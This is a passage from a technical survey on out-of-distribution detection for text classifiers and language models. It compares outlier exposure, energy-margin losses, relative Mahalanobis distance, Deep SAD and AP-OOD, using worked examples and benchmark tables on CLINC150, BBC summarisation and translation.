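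The separate classifier performed worse than the extra class with the same 250 outliers, but both versions of it had a problem with their training data. The first balanced the classes by discarding 14,000 of the in-scope queries, which left six or seven per intent. In the second, 98% of the outliers were Wikipedia sentences, and a detector trained on those mostly learns to recognise Wikipedia sentences. Adding them raised recall for three simpler classifiers but lowered it for the two strongest, from 46.5% to 40.4% for BERT and from 52.8% to 32.4% for a network using sentence embeddings.

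Part of the low recall probably comes from the proportion of out-of-scope queries in the data rather than from the classifiers' designs. The extra-class systems rejected a query only when out-of-scope was the most likely class. The odds of an out-of-scope query were 1 to 150 in training but 1 to 4.5 in the test set. Under the correction for a changed share of outliers, a well-calibrated classifier's out-of-scope odds should have been multiplied by about 33 before it made its decisions. Consistent with this, halving the in-scope training data, which doubles the odds of an outlier, raised out-of-scope recall for all seven classifiers, although the rise for BERT was tiny.

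### Newer results on the same queries

In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) repeated the test with newer models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with an extra class trained on 250 out-of-scope queries. Its in-scope accuracy was 96.0% and its out-of-scope recall was 58.1%, almost the same as BERT's seven years earlier. A logistic regression on word and word-pair counts had a recall of 36.4%.

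Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, also received the 150 intent names and the option to answer that a query was out of scope. Without training on any of the queries, it had an out-of-scope recall of 85.6% and an in-scope accuracy of 89.2%.

Claude, a general language model given a list of intents, rejects far more unsupported queries than RoBERTa, a classifier trained to do so, but it also raises many more false alarms. Rodrigues and Vas report F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct). These scores imply a precision of about 98% for RoBERTa and 84% for Claude, or around 10 false alarms on the 4,500 in-scope queries for RoBERTa and around 160 for Claude. If only 1% of queries were out of scope, about 70% of RoBERTa's flags would be correct, compared with about 20% of Claude's.

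RoBERTa could therefore catch more outliers, possibly many more, if its threshold allowed more false alarms, but the results don't show how many. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, fine-tuned BERT on CLINC150 without outliers, and its maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.970. A ranking that good can still give low recall if the cut-off is too strict. We won't know how Claude and RoBERTa compare until someone tests them at the same false-alarm rate.

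RoBERTa was faster and cheaper to run than Claude, but less flexible. It took 2.4 milliseconds per query, while Claude typically took 981 milliseconds and cost $0.25 per thousand queries. However, any classifier with fixed outputs needs retraining when its scope changes. Rodrigues and Vas split the intents into two sets of 75 and trained RoBERTa on the first. It scored 0% on the second because it had no outputs for those intents, while Claude reached about 94% on each set given only the intent names. If a detector has an explicit OOD label, adding an intent may also make some of its old training labels wrong, because queries labeled out-of-scope may now be in scope.

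Large language models also have trouble with long lists of options. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) reports that on one corpus of group conversations, all the large models tested were better at detecting out-of-scope requests when they had fewer intents to choose from. Claude's recall with 150 intents suggests that long lists don't always cause this problem, but Rodrigues and Vas tested only one large model.

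### Logistic regression on a frozen model's embeddings

The remaining design leaves the language model unchanged and trains a linear classifier on its embeddings. Ren and colleagues did this for their BBC summariser and for an English–French translation model. They averaged the token vectors of each input into one vector z, as for the Mahalanobis distance. The ID examples were 10,000 BBC articles for summarisation and 100,000 sentences from the training data for translation. The auxiliary outliers, which they call background data, were the same number of texts from C4 and from ParaCrawl, a web crawl of translated sentences. The classifier minimises cross-entropy between the two groups, and its OOD score is the log odds:

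s(x) = wᵀz + b

The language model has already computed the token vectors, so the detector only has to average them and take one weighted sum. For the translation model, whose vectors have 512 numbers, the detector consists of 513 numbers. The score could also update while the model reads a prompt. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this on CLINC150 with an ID-only detector, which scores the average of the vectors so far at every token.

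Ren and colleagues also applied the method to outputs by averaging the vectors of the text the model generates. This detects an outlier only after the model has answered. For summarisation, it often worked about as well as using the inputs.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The same background data can improve the Mahalanobis distance. Plain Mahalanobis distance adds up squared deviations over all directions in the embedding space, most of which may be unrelated to the shift. Suppose the embeddings have 512 independent dimensions with variance 1, and outliers differ from ID texts only in the first, where their mean is 4 instead of 0. A score that used only the first dimension would have an AUROC of 0.998. In the full squared distance, the shift adds an average of 16 to a sum that has mean 512 and standard deviation 32 for ID texts, so the AUROC drops to about 0.64.

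Relative Mahalanobis distance removes much of this noise by subtracting the distance to a second Gaussian:

RMD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) − (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀)

Here μ₀ and Σ₀ are the mean and covariance of the background embeddings. In directions where the two Gaussians agree, the terms cancel.

Ren, Fort and colleagues introduced the method for classifiers, using no outliers. They fitted one Gaussian to each class and a background Gaussian to all ID classes together. On CLINC150, this raised the AUROC of a pretrained BERT from 0.755 to 0.920. After fine-tuning, the method made no useful difference (0.976, compared with 0.979 for the plain distance), perhaps because fine-tuning had already removed most of the irrelevant variation. A summariser has no classes, so Ren and colleagues fit the background Gaussian to C4 instead, which makes the method a trained detector in the sense used here.

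The relative distance is closely related to logistic regression. Let p be the density of the ID Gaussian and q that of the background Gaussian. The log density of a Gaussian is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, plus a constant, so

log [q(z) / p(z)] = ½ RMD(z) + ½ log(|Σ| / |Σ₀|)

The last term doesn't depend on z. Relative Mahalanobis distance therefore ranks inputs by the density ratio, on the assumption that both groups are Gaussian. Now suppose the two covariance matrices are equal. The terms in zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z cancel, and what is left is linear:

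log [q(z) / p(z)] = wᵀz + b

w = Σ⁻¹ (μ₀ − μ)

b = ½ (μᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ − μ₀ᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ₀)

With equal numbers of ID and background texts, this log ratio equals the log odds that a text belongs to the background, which is what logistic regression estimates. The two methods then differ only in how they find w and b. Logistic regression fits them directly to the labels, while the relative distance method computes them from the means and the covariance.

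When the covariances differ, the relative distance keeps a quadratic term, zᵀ (Σ⁻¹ − Σ₀⁻¹) z, which can matter a lot. In the earlier one-dimensional example with broad outliers, a logistic regression on x could not separate the outliers from the in-distribution data, because the two means are equal and w is zero. But the relative distance requires many more parameters than logistic regression, about 264,000 compared with 513 for the translation model.

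### Results on summarisation and translation

The table gives AUROCs for the input embeddings. The first five rows are for the summariser and the rest for the translation model.

| Outliers | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail articles | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.997 |
| Articles from 38 publishers | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.959 |
| Reddit stories | 0.974 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
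| Forum discussions | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| News discussions | 0.670 | 0.863 | 0.904 |
| Legal text | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.485 |
| Medical text | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.813 |
| Koran | 0.737 | 0.957 | 0.963 |
| IT text | 0.828 | 0.959 | 0.928 |
| Subtitles | 0.900 | 0.969 | 0.950 |
| Reddit comments | 0.668 | 0.943 | 0.963 |

Background data help most on near outliers. Plain Mahalanobis distance barely distinguished CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles, while logistic regression separated them almost perfectly, even though its labelled training outliers came from neither CNN nor the Daily Mail. The summariser's perplexity, which measures how improbable its output is under the model, had an AUROC of 0.424, so by this measure the CNN and Daily Mail articles looked slightly more normal than the BBC ones.

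The experiment doesn't show which features the logistic regression used to reach 0.997. A feature that BBC articles have, but C4 texts and CNN and Daily Mail articles lack, would be enough. It could be something about the writing, or something as trivial as how the dataset's creators extracted the articles from web pages.

Legal text is the clear failure, and Ren and colleagues suggest that its word overlap with the training data is one reason. Averaged over sequences of one to four words, the overlap was 7.7%, compared with 8.3% for held-out ID text and 4.3% for medical text. But overlap doesn't predict every result, since medical text had less of it than the news discussions and was still harder to detect.

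The choice of background data also affects this case. Ren and colleagues replaced ParaCrawl with sentences from C4 and concluded that their method is robust, since most AUROCs changed only a little. For logistic regression on legal text, however, the AUROC fell from 0.485 to 0.285. This can happen because a detector trained against a web crawl learns a density ratio, which measures whether a text looks more like the ID data or the web. Legal text can be further from the web than ordinary ID text is.

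This failure may be harmless to the translation model's operator, because a detector that flagged the legal text would have blocked some of the model's best translations. The model translated the legal text better than any other test set, including held-out ID text (0.781 against 0.674 on BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality).

Logistic regression also gave near outliers (news from other publishers) and far outliers (forums and dialogues) largely overlapping scores, a weakness that its AUROCs don't reflect. Its score therefore shows that a text is not a BBC article, but not how different it is. Relative Mahalanobis distance placed the near outliers between the ID articles and the far outliers. Its quadratic term may explain this, because it lets the score grow with distance in many directions, while a linear score depends on position along only one. Ren and colleagues therefore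 prefer the relative distance for deciding when a model should answer despite a shift, even though logistic regression had the higher AUROC on most of their test sets.

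## Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure keeps the task classifier's K outputs and changes only its training. The classifier learns to predict the correct class for ID texts and to spread its probability evenly over all K classes for auxiliary outliers. This makes the maximum softmax probability a much better OOD score. Earlier work had trained image classifiers to make low-confidence predictions on artificial images. Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the artificial images with a large and varied collection of real data, and applied the method to text as well.

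### The loss and its weight

Let f(k | x) be the probability that the classifier gives to class k. The loss is

L = (average over ID texts of −log f(y | x)) + λ × (average over outliers of −(1/K) Σₖ log f(k | x′))

where y is the correct class of an ID text x, and x′ is an outlier. The first term is the ordinary task loss. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the classifier's prediction, and it reaches its minimum, log K, when every class gets a probability of 1/K.

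The weight λ sets how much the second term counts. With λ written out, the ideal prediction behind the outlier exposure score given earlier is

f(k | x) = [p(x) p(k | x) + λ q(x)/K] / [p(x) + λ q(x)]

where p(k | x) is the true probability of class k for an ID input. So λ plays the same role as the ratio of outliers to ID examples in a binary classifier's training set. Suppose a three-class news classifier meets a text that is equally likely to come from the ID data and the web crawl, and whose true class has a probability of 0.9. With λ = 0.1, the ideal classifier gives that class 0.85. With λ = 1 it gives 0.62, and with λ = 10 only 0.38.

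The outlier term adds the same amount to every class, so the most likely class stays the most likely. In the ideal case, outlier exposure lowers confidence without changing the classifier's answers. Real classifiers have limited data and capacity, so their accuracy can change.

### One training step

Suppose the news classifier's classes are sport, business and politics. The training batch contains one ID text, a football report, and one outlier, a sentence from a recipe. For the football report, the raw values are (2, 1, 0), which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For the recipe, they are (3, 1, 0), which become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier gives the recipe a higher probability of being about sport than it gives the football report.

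The task loss on the report is −log 0.67 = 0.41. The outlier loss on the recipe is 1.84, and the lowest it could be is log 3 = 1.10. With λ = 1, the total loss is 2.24.

The derivative of the task loss with respect to each raw value is the predicted probability minus 1 for the correct class, and the predicted probability for the others. For the outlier loss, it is the predicted probability minus 1/3 for every class. The derivatives are therefore (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09) for the report and (0.51, −0.22, −0.29) for the recipe. Training actually adjusts weights that both texts share, but if it could adjust the raw values directly, with a step size of 1, they would become (2.33, 0.76, −0.09) and (2.49, 1.22, 0.29). The classifier's confidence in "sport" would rise from 0.67 to 0.77 for the report and fall from 0.84 to 0.72 for the recipe, so it would now be higher for the report, as it should be.

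### Results on text classifiers

Hendrycks and colleagues used the same three ID datasets that Thulasidasan and colleagues later used: 20 Newsgroups (about 19,000 posts on 20 topics), TREC (about 6,000 questions of 50 types) and SST (about 10,000 sentences, each positive or negative). They trained classifiers with two layers of gated recurrent units (GRUs). They took the auxiliary outliers from WikiText-2, a Wikipedia corpus of about two million words, and set λ to 1.

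The test outliers came from ten sources: sentence pairs from the inference dataset SNLI, IMDB film reviews, image captions from Multi30K, English sentences from the translation dataset WMT16, Yelp reviews, and the five parts of the English Web Treebank (blogs, newsgroups, emails, reviews, and questions with answers). The table gives averages over these sources and ten training runs. False alarms are the ID texts that the detector flags when it catches 90% of outliers.

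| ID data | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, outlier exposure | False alarms, ordinary training | False alarms, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.827 | 0.977 | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| TREC | 0.821 | 0.993 | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| SST | 0.616 | 0.893 | 74.9% | 27.3% |

These gains are very large. SST started lowest, probably because a two-class classifier is confident about any text that sounds clearly positive or negative, whatever its subject.

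To avoid overlap between the training and test outliers, the experimenters took the training text from Wikipedia and the test text from ten other sources. They also deleted every image that appeared in the CIFAR datasets from the auxiliary image collection, which came from all over the web.

Taking the training and test outliers from separate sources prevents them from sharing examples, but they can still share features. Every ID text in TREC is a question, and encyclopedia articles contain hardly any questions. A classifier could therefore come close to an AUROC of 0.993 by learning to assign low confidence to statements. The results for individual sources fit this explanation, since the lowest AUROC for TREC, 0.977, was on web questions and answers. That score is still high, so this shortcut can't fully explain the results.

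### Models without class labels

A language model that predicts the next word has no topic classes to be unsure about. For models like this, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a ranking loss, which compares the log probabilities that the model gives to an ID example x and an outlier x′:

max(0, m + log P(x′) − log P(x))

The loss is zero once the ID example's log probability is higher than the outlier's by at least the margin m. For example, if m is 1 and the log probabilities per word are −3.0 for the ID text and −3.5 for the outlier, the loss is 0.5. It drops to zero if the outlier's log probability falls to −4.0. At test time, a low log probability marks a text as OOD.

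They used the ranking loss for a model that generates images. For language models, they used a loss closer to the classifier version, which pushed each next-word prediction on WikiText-2 towards the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The ID data were news text from the Penn Treebank, and the test outliers came from the English Web Treebank. The AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.99 for a word-level model and improved less for a character-level model.

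### Entropy regularisation

Intent classifiers often give high confidence to unsupported requests that are phrased like supported ones. Zheng, Chen and Huang (2019), in *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems*, give the example of a user who says "Turn on the Bluetooth please" to a phone that has no Bluetooth. Their loss rewards high entropy, a measure of how spread out the prediction is:

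L = task loss − α × (average over outliers of H(x′)), with H(x′) = −Σₖ f(k | x′) log f(k | x′)

They set α to 1. Entropy is highest when the prediction is uniform, so this loss has the same target as outlier exposure. Both losses penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction and the uniform distribution, but they take the two distributions in opposite order.

Zheng and colleagues tested the loss on CLINC150 and on Chinese requests to Bixby, Samsung's voice assistant. For Bixby, they held out 310 of the 1,310 intents as outliers, which made the outliers very similar to the ID requests. They also tested the Bixby classifiers on chit-chat and nonsense from user logs. All the classifiers were convolutional networks. The table gives their AUROCs.

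| Training outliers | CLINC150 | Bixby, held-out intents | Bixby, chit-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.929 | 0.727 | 0.884 |
| ID requests with random words replaced | 0.940 | 0.732 | 0.963 |
| Artificial requests from a generator | 0.954 | 0.738 | 0.985 |
| Unlabelled requests | 0.935 | 0.337 | 0.928 |

The loss helped a lot on chit-chat but hardly at all on the held-out intents. A better generator, which also learned from unlabelled requests, raised the AUROC on those intents to only 0.759.

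The last row shows what can happen when the training "outliers" are largely ID. Bixby's were 20,000 requests from user logs, and most users presumably ask for things the assistant can do. The loss then trains the classifier to have low confidence on supported requests. The classifier ranked requests with held-out intents as more normal than ID requests about two-thirds of the time. It still did better on chit-chat than the classifier trained without outliers, so a test on far outliers alone would have made this training set look useful.

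### Confidence control

Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, change the outlier term and add a term for ID texts:

L = task loss + λ₁ (A − C)² + λ₂ × (sum over outliers of Σₖ |1/K − f(k | x′)|)

A is the classifier's accuracy on its training data, and C is its average maximum probability on ID texts. If the classifier is right 90% of the time but its average confidence is 98%, the middle term is λ₁ × 0.08². This term penalizes the overconfidence that neural networks tend to develop. Because A is low at the start of training, Papadopoulos and colleagues first train on the task loss alone, then fix A and fine-tune with the full loss.

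The last term replaces cross-entropy with absolute differences, which add up to twice the total variation distance from the uniform distribution. Papadopoulos and colleagues prefer this distance partly because it is symmetric and pulls every class probability towards 1/K. But it has a drawback, which we can see by comparing how strongly the three losses push down an outlier's highest raw value. The middle column below uses the recipe from the training step, and the last column uses an outlier with probabilities of 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005. All weights are 1.

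| Outlier loss | Push at a confidence of 0.84 | Push at a confidence of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with uniform (outlier exposure) | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Negative entropy | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Absolute differences | 0.26 | 0.02 |

Outlier exposure has the largest gradients on the outliers that the classifier labels most confidently, while the other two losses have almost no gradient there. Giving either of those losses a larger weight can't correct this, because the weight scales its gradients on all outliers by the same factor. The smaller gradients could be an advantage if the most confidently labeled "outliers" are in-distribution texts that were included in the auxiliary corpus by mistake.

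Confidence control did better than plain outlier exposure on text. Papadopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiments with the same datasets, recurrent networks and Wikipedia outliers. With 20 Newsgroups as the ID data, false alarms fell from 4.9% to 0.6%. With TREC, they stayed at 0.8%, which left little room for improvement. With SST, they fell from 27.3% to 17.9%, but two of the ten test sources have identical results on all three metrics, which looks like a copying error. Without those two sources, false alarms fell from 26.8% to 13.2%, so the improvement doesn't depend on them.

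These results don't show which of the two changes helped. Papadopoulos and colleagues separated their effects only for image classifiers, where the confidence term mostly protected accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 75.7% with ordinary training, 71.3% with the new outlier term alone and 73.1% with both terms. Detection was about equally good with and without the confidence term.

### Energy with margins

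Softmax discards some of the information in a classifier's raw values. The raw values (4, 1, 0) and (9, 6, 5) give exactly the same probabilities, with a maximum of 0.94, because adding a constant to every raw value doesn't affect softmax. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, propose a score that keeps this information, the energy:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(aₖ)

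The two examples have energies of −4.07 and −9.07. A higher energy means that the input is more likely to be OOD.

Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the density of the ID data, which would make it a better score than softmax confidence even without training on outliers. However, nothing in the task loss ties energy to density. The loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so a classifier could give any input any energy, without changing the loss, by adding a constant to all its raw values. Ordinary training does still tend to lower the energy of ID inputs, because it raises the raw value of the correct class.

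Training with outliers does fix the energies. Liu and colleagues add two penalties to the task loss:

L = task loss + λ × [average over ID inputs of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + average over outliers of max(0, m_out − E(x′))²]

The designer chooses the margins m_in and m_out. With m_in = −8 and m_out = −5, an ID text with an energy of −9.07 has no penalty, and neither does an outlier with an energy of −4.07. If the two energies were swapped, the penalties would be 15.5 for the ID text and 16.5 for the outlier. Outlier exposure penalizes an outlier until its prediction is uniform, but this loss is zero once an input is on the right side of its margin. An outlier may therefore still get a confident label, as long as its logits are low overall.

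Liu and colleagues tested the loss only on images. Ouyang, Ye and colleagues (2021) applied it to BERT on CLINC150 in *Energy-based Unknown Intent Detection with Data Manipulation*, using the same margins as above and λ = 0.1. AUPR here treats outliers as the positive class.

| Score and loss | Training outliers | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | None | 0.955 | 0.814 |
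| Energy | None | 0.967 | 0.897 |
| Energy with margins | 14,750 Wikipedia sentences | 0.961 | 0.889 |
| Energy with margins | Altered ID queries | 0.973 | 0.914 |
| Maximum softmax probability, pushed towards uniform | Altered ID queries | 0.972 | 0.903 |

Ouyang and colleagues found that using Wikipedia sentences as outliers made detection slightly worse, even with the best of the several settings they tried. Artificial outliers, which they made by replacing the words that carry a query's intent, worked better. With these outliers, the energy loss and the loss that pushes predictions towards uniform had almost the same AUROC. The choice of outliers therefore mattered more than the choice of loss, as one would expect from the density-ratio theory.

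The Wikipedia result contrasts sharply with the large gains that Hendrycks and colleagues got from the same kind of text. Two differences may explain this. Their test outliers were mostly far from the ID data, while the out-of-scope queries in CLINC150 are near outliers that don't resemble encyclopedia text. BERT was also pretrained on a large corpus and already had an AUROC of 0.967, so it had much less room to improve than the recurrent networks, which started between 0.62 and 0.83. Nobody has separated these two explanations on the same data.

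### Effects on the task model

A separate detector doesn't affect the task model's answers, so an operator can add, replace or remove it without retesting that model. Outlier exposure changes the weights that produce those answers. It also requires access to the weights, which many users of commercial models don't have.

The effect on accuracy depends on the outliers. On CLINC150, Zheng and colleagues measured 92.6% accuracy on supported queries with ordinary training. Entropy regularisation raised it to 93.3% with the generated outliers, but lowered it to 91.0% with the randomly altered queries and to 89.8% with the unlabelled mixture. The last two still gave higher AUROCs than ordinary training, so comparing AUROCs alone would miss the loss of accuracy. These accuracies are for ID inputs, and the loss can be greater under background shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the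 Wrong Questions* (2025) reports losses of over 10% for an image classifier.

Outlier exposure also changes how the classifier's confidence should be interpreted. In the ideal case, as shown above, a text whose class is 90% certain may get a probability of only 62% because similar texts occur in the auxiliary corpus. If the system also uses confidence to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, it will need a new threshold. The extra term in confidence control counteracts this problem, and on SST it brought the classifier's confidence closer to its accuracy than ordinary training did.

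Outlier exposure disturbs an existing classifier less than adding an OOD class does. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) compares the two methods on photos of plants. For outlier exposure, the experimenters fine-tuned their existing classifier at a much lower learning rate. For the extra class, they retrained from the general pretrained weights, because a new class disrupts the features that a fine-tuned model has learned.

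### Generative language models

Other recent work on outlier exposure also concerns images. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds on a variant that blends an ID image and an outlier into one training example. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses a generative language model that also accepts images, but only to suggest outliers for an image detector. None of these papers trains a language model to give low-confidence predictions on outliers.

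The loss would be easy to adapt to a model with a narrow task, such as the BBC summariser. The developer could fine-tune the model on news articles and push its next-word predictions towards a uniform distribution on other web text. The model would then lose the ability to write sensibly about anything else, which may be acceptable if the system rejects those inputs.

The same loss would be a poor fit for a general assistant. An operator who deploys the assistant in a banking app may want to flag requests for sonnets, but a model trained to predict random words after such a request can't write a refusal. A ranking loss is milder because it only requires the outlier to be less probable than the ID text by some margin. But it still lowers the probability of good text, and another operator using the same weights may want sonnets. A detector that uses the model's embeddings without changing its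 weights avoids this conflict.

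## How many labelled outliers are needed, and which ones help

In experiments on text, eight outliers have been enough to detect some shifts, while 100,000 have made detection of others worse. The outliers' variety (how many different kinds they include) and closeness to the ID data also matter. More outliers of one kind make the density ratio estimate more precise for that kind. More variety lets the detector estimate the ratio for a wider range of inputs. Closeness affects which features the detector has to learn. A classifier can tell recipes from banking questions by their vocabulary, but vocabulary won't help it detect a question about a type of loan that the bank doesn't offer.

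### Cost and selection bias

Outliers are harder to collect than ID data. Lang and colleagues point out in their survey that language allows endless combinations, so no collection can cover every unseen case. In some fields outliers are also rare. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of sound recordings of industrial machines, which seldom break down.

Developers therefore tend to use whatever outliers are convenient. Suppose a team building a banking assistant asks colleagues to write 200 requests that it shouldn't handle. The colleagues may write mostly about sport and the weather, while real customers ask about another bank's app. Another 2,000 requests from the same colleagues would only give a better estimate of the colleagues' distribution, which differs from the customers'. Lang et al. warn that this kind of selection bias can hurt a detector's performance on new outliers. *Deep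 Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks* (2019) similarly notes that few-shot classification works because later inputs belong to the same class as the few labelled examples, whereas a new outlier may have nothing in common with the labelled ones.

How much it helps to label more outliers depends on how varied they are. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds of outlier. If a team labels 100 outliers at random, about 90% of future outliers will be of a kind it has never seen. With 1,000 labels this falls to 37%, and with 5,000 to under 1%. But if the team's source produces only 50 of the kinds, at least 95% of future outliers will be of an unseen kind, however many the team labels.

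### Deep SAD

One response to this problem is to use outliers without assuming that they resemble each other. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, argue that an ordinary classifier learns to recognise only anomalies similar to those in its training data. Their method, Deep SAD, extends an ID-only method called Deep SVDD, which trains a network φ to map ID inputs close to a fixed point c. The OOD score is the distance from c. Deep SAD adds a term that pushes labelled outliers away from c. Leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, and treating all the normal data alike, the loss is

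L = 1/(n + m) × [sum over ID inputs of ‖φ(x) − c‖² + η × sum over outliers of 1/‖φ(x′) − c‖²]

where n and m are the numbers of ID inputs and outliers, and η sets the weight of the outliers. An outlier at a squared distance of 0.1 adds 10η to the sum, and one at a squared distance of 4 adds only 0.25η. Ruff and colleagues also tried subtracting the outliers' squared distances instead, but that loss has no lower limit, and training diverged.

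The loss is low for outliers far from c in any direction, so they don't have to form a cluster. In the earlier one-dimensional example, scoring points by their distance from zero would catch outliers on both sides, whereas the classifier trained on N(2,1) missed those around −4. However, φ is learned, so it may not map a new kind of outlier far from c.

The labelled outliers may also contribute less to Deep SAD's performance than its design suggests. *Deep Variational Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (2019) attributes Deep SAD's main strength to its pre-training with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its inputs and reconstruct them.

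### Attention pooling in AP-OOD

Hofmann and colleagues ran the most detailed test on text of how the number of outliers affects detection. Their detector, AP-OOD, can train with or without outliers. It also addresses the problem that averaging a text's token vectors can hide the difference between in-distribution texts and outliers.

The method starts from the fact that the squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum of squared differences along several directions:

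(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) = Σⱼ (wⱼᵀz − wⱼᵀμ)²

The covariance matrix determines the vectors wⱼ. AP-OOD learns them instead, and also uses each one to decide which tokens count. For a text with token vectors h₁ to hₜ, the weight of token i for direction j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(β wⱼᵀhᵢ) / Σₖ exp(β wⱼᵀhₖ)

and the weighted average zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼhᵢ replaces the plain average z. This is called attention pooling. The same operation on the tokens of all the ID training texts together gives μⱼ. The OOD score is then, up to a constant,

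d² = Σⱼ (wⱼᵀzⱼ − wⱼᵀμⱼ)²

If β is zero, every token gets the same weight. The score is then the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, provided there are as many directions as embedding dimensions and the texts are of equal length.

Attention pooling with a single direction w = (1, 1) and β = 1 separates the two groups in the toy case described earlier. An ID text has tokens near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which give wᵀh values of 2 and −2. The first token gets 98% of the weight, so the pooled value is 1.93. The ID data as a whole give the same value, so d² is zero. An outlier has tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1), which both give a wᵀh value of 0, so the pooled value is 0 and d² is 3.7.

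Without outliers, AP-OOD minimises the average d² on ID texts minus Σⱼ log ‖wⱼ‖². The second term keeps the vectors from shrinking to zero, which would make every distance zero. With N ID texts and N′ outliers, the loss becomes

L = 1/(N + N′) × [sum over ID texts of d² − λ × sum over outliers of log(1 − exp(−d²))]

This is the cross-entropy of a classifier that assigns each text a probability exp(−d²) of being ID, with a weight λ on the outliers. With λ = 1, an outlier adds 2.35 to the sum if its d² is 0.1, and 0.05 if its d² is 3. Shrinking the vectors to zero would now make the loss on outliers infinite, so the logarithm of their length is no longer needed.

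### From zero to 10,000 web texts

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on PEGASUS, a summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC articles. They froze the model and trained only the detectors, using 100,000 ID texts and between 0 and 10,000 texts from the web corpus C4. The comparison included logistic regression, relative Mahalanobis distance and Deep SAD. The table gives FPR95, here the share of outliers accepted, for the input embeddings. Its means also cover Reddit posts and chat dialogues.

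| Detector | Web texts | CNN/Daily Mail | 38 publishers | Mean of four test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0 | 92.16% | 64.02% | 39.69% |
| Deep SVDD | 0 | 74.20% | 36.05% | 27.84% |
| AP-OOD | 0 | 12.88% | 5.78% | 4.67% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 10,000 | 62.60% | 28.41% | 22.75% |
| Logistic regression | 10,000 | 1.81% | 2.04% | 0.97% |
| Deep SAD | 10,000 | 1.18% | 1.49% | 0.67% |
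| AP-OOD | 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.39% | 0.11% |

The main result is a fall from 27.84% to 4.67%, achieved without outliers by pooling tokens better. But logistic regression on plain averages got below 4.67% once it had 10,000 web texts as outliers. On this task, an easily obtained sample of web pages therefore helped more than better pooling, and using both helped most.

The number of labelled outliers needed depended on the test set. On Reddit posts and dialogues, which are far outliers, every trained detector except relative Mahalanobis distance was nearly perfect with eight web texts. On CNN, Daily Mail and other news articles, AP-OOD kept improving as the number of web texts grew, and it had the highest AUROC at every number tested. Relative Mahalanobis distance couldn't run with fewer than 1,024 web texts, because it must invert a covariance matrix estimated from them.

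This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of outliers, because ten thousand random web texts are also more varied than eight. Going from eight to ten thousand requests written by a few colleagues might help much less.

Even for the detectors with "0" web texts, Hofmann and colleagues used outliers from a separate sample of C4 to choose settings such as β. In one comparison of AP-OOD without training outliers, the mean FPR95 was 4.0% with β = 0.25, 10.9% with β = 1 and 58.6% with β = 0. An operator with no outliers at all would have to guess β, though AP-OOD was well ahead of Deep SVDD even at β = 1.

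Only the version of AP-OOD trained without outliers was tested on a decoder-only model, the design behind today's chat assistants. On Pythia-160M, a small model of this type, it accepted 55.8% of outliers on average, compared with 59.3% for perplexity. How much training on outliers would improve detection on such models is an open question.

### When 100,000 outliers make detection worse

The translation experiment gave a less favourable result. It follows Ren and colleagues' set-up, with 100,000 ParaCrawl sentences as outliers. The table shows AP-OOD's FPR95 for the input embeddings.

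| Test outliers | Without outliers | With 100,000 outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Koran | 91.1% | 11.6% |
| Subtitles | 66.4% | 29.3% |
| IT text | 21.9% | 16.9% |
| News discussions, first set | 87.9% | 49.0% |
| News discussions, second set | 89.1% | 49.5% |
| News articles | 95.1% | 63.2% |
| Medical text | 61.6% | 79.8% |
| Legal text | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Mean | 75.3% | 49.4% |

The outliers improved detection on six of the eight test sets, by a very large margin on the Koran, but worsened it on medical and legal text. With outliers, the detector accepted legal text slightly more often than in-distribution text, which it accepts 95% of the time.

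The cause seems to be the choice of outliers rather than anything specific to AP-OOD. The four detectors trained on outliers accepted 79–82% of the medical texts, while the four ID-only detectors that used the same embeddings accepted 62–69%. On legal text, the trained detectors accepted 96–97% and the ID-only detectors 89–92%. More sentences from ParaCrawl would be unlikely to correct this, since all four trained detectors made the same error after training on 100,000 of them.

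Adding the outliers would make a detector set to accept 95% of ID inputs let through 18 percentage points more medical text. AUROC does not reflect this damage. It rose slightly, from 0.802 to 0.813, because the outliers improved the ranking of some medical texts while pushing others deeper into the ID range.

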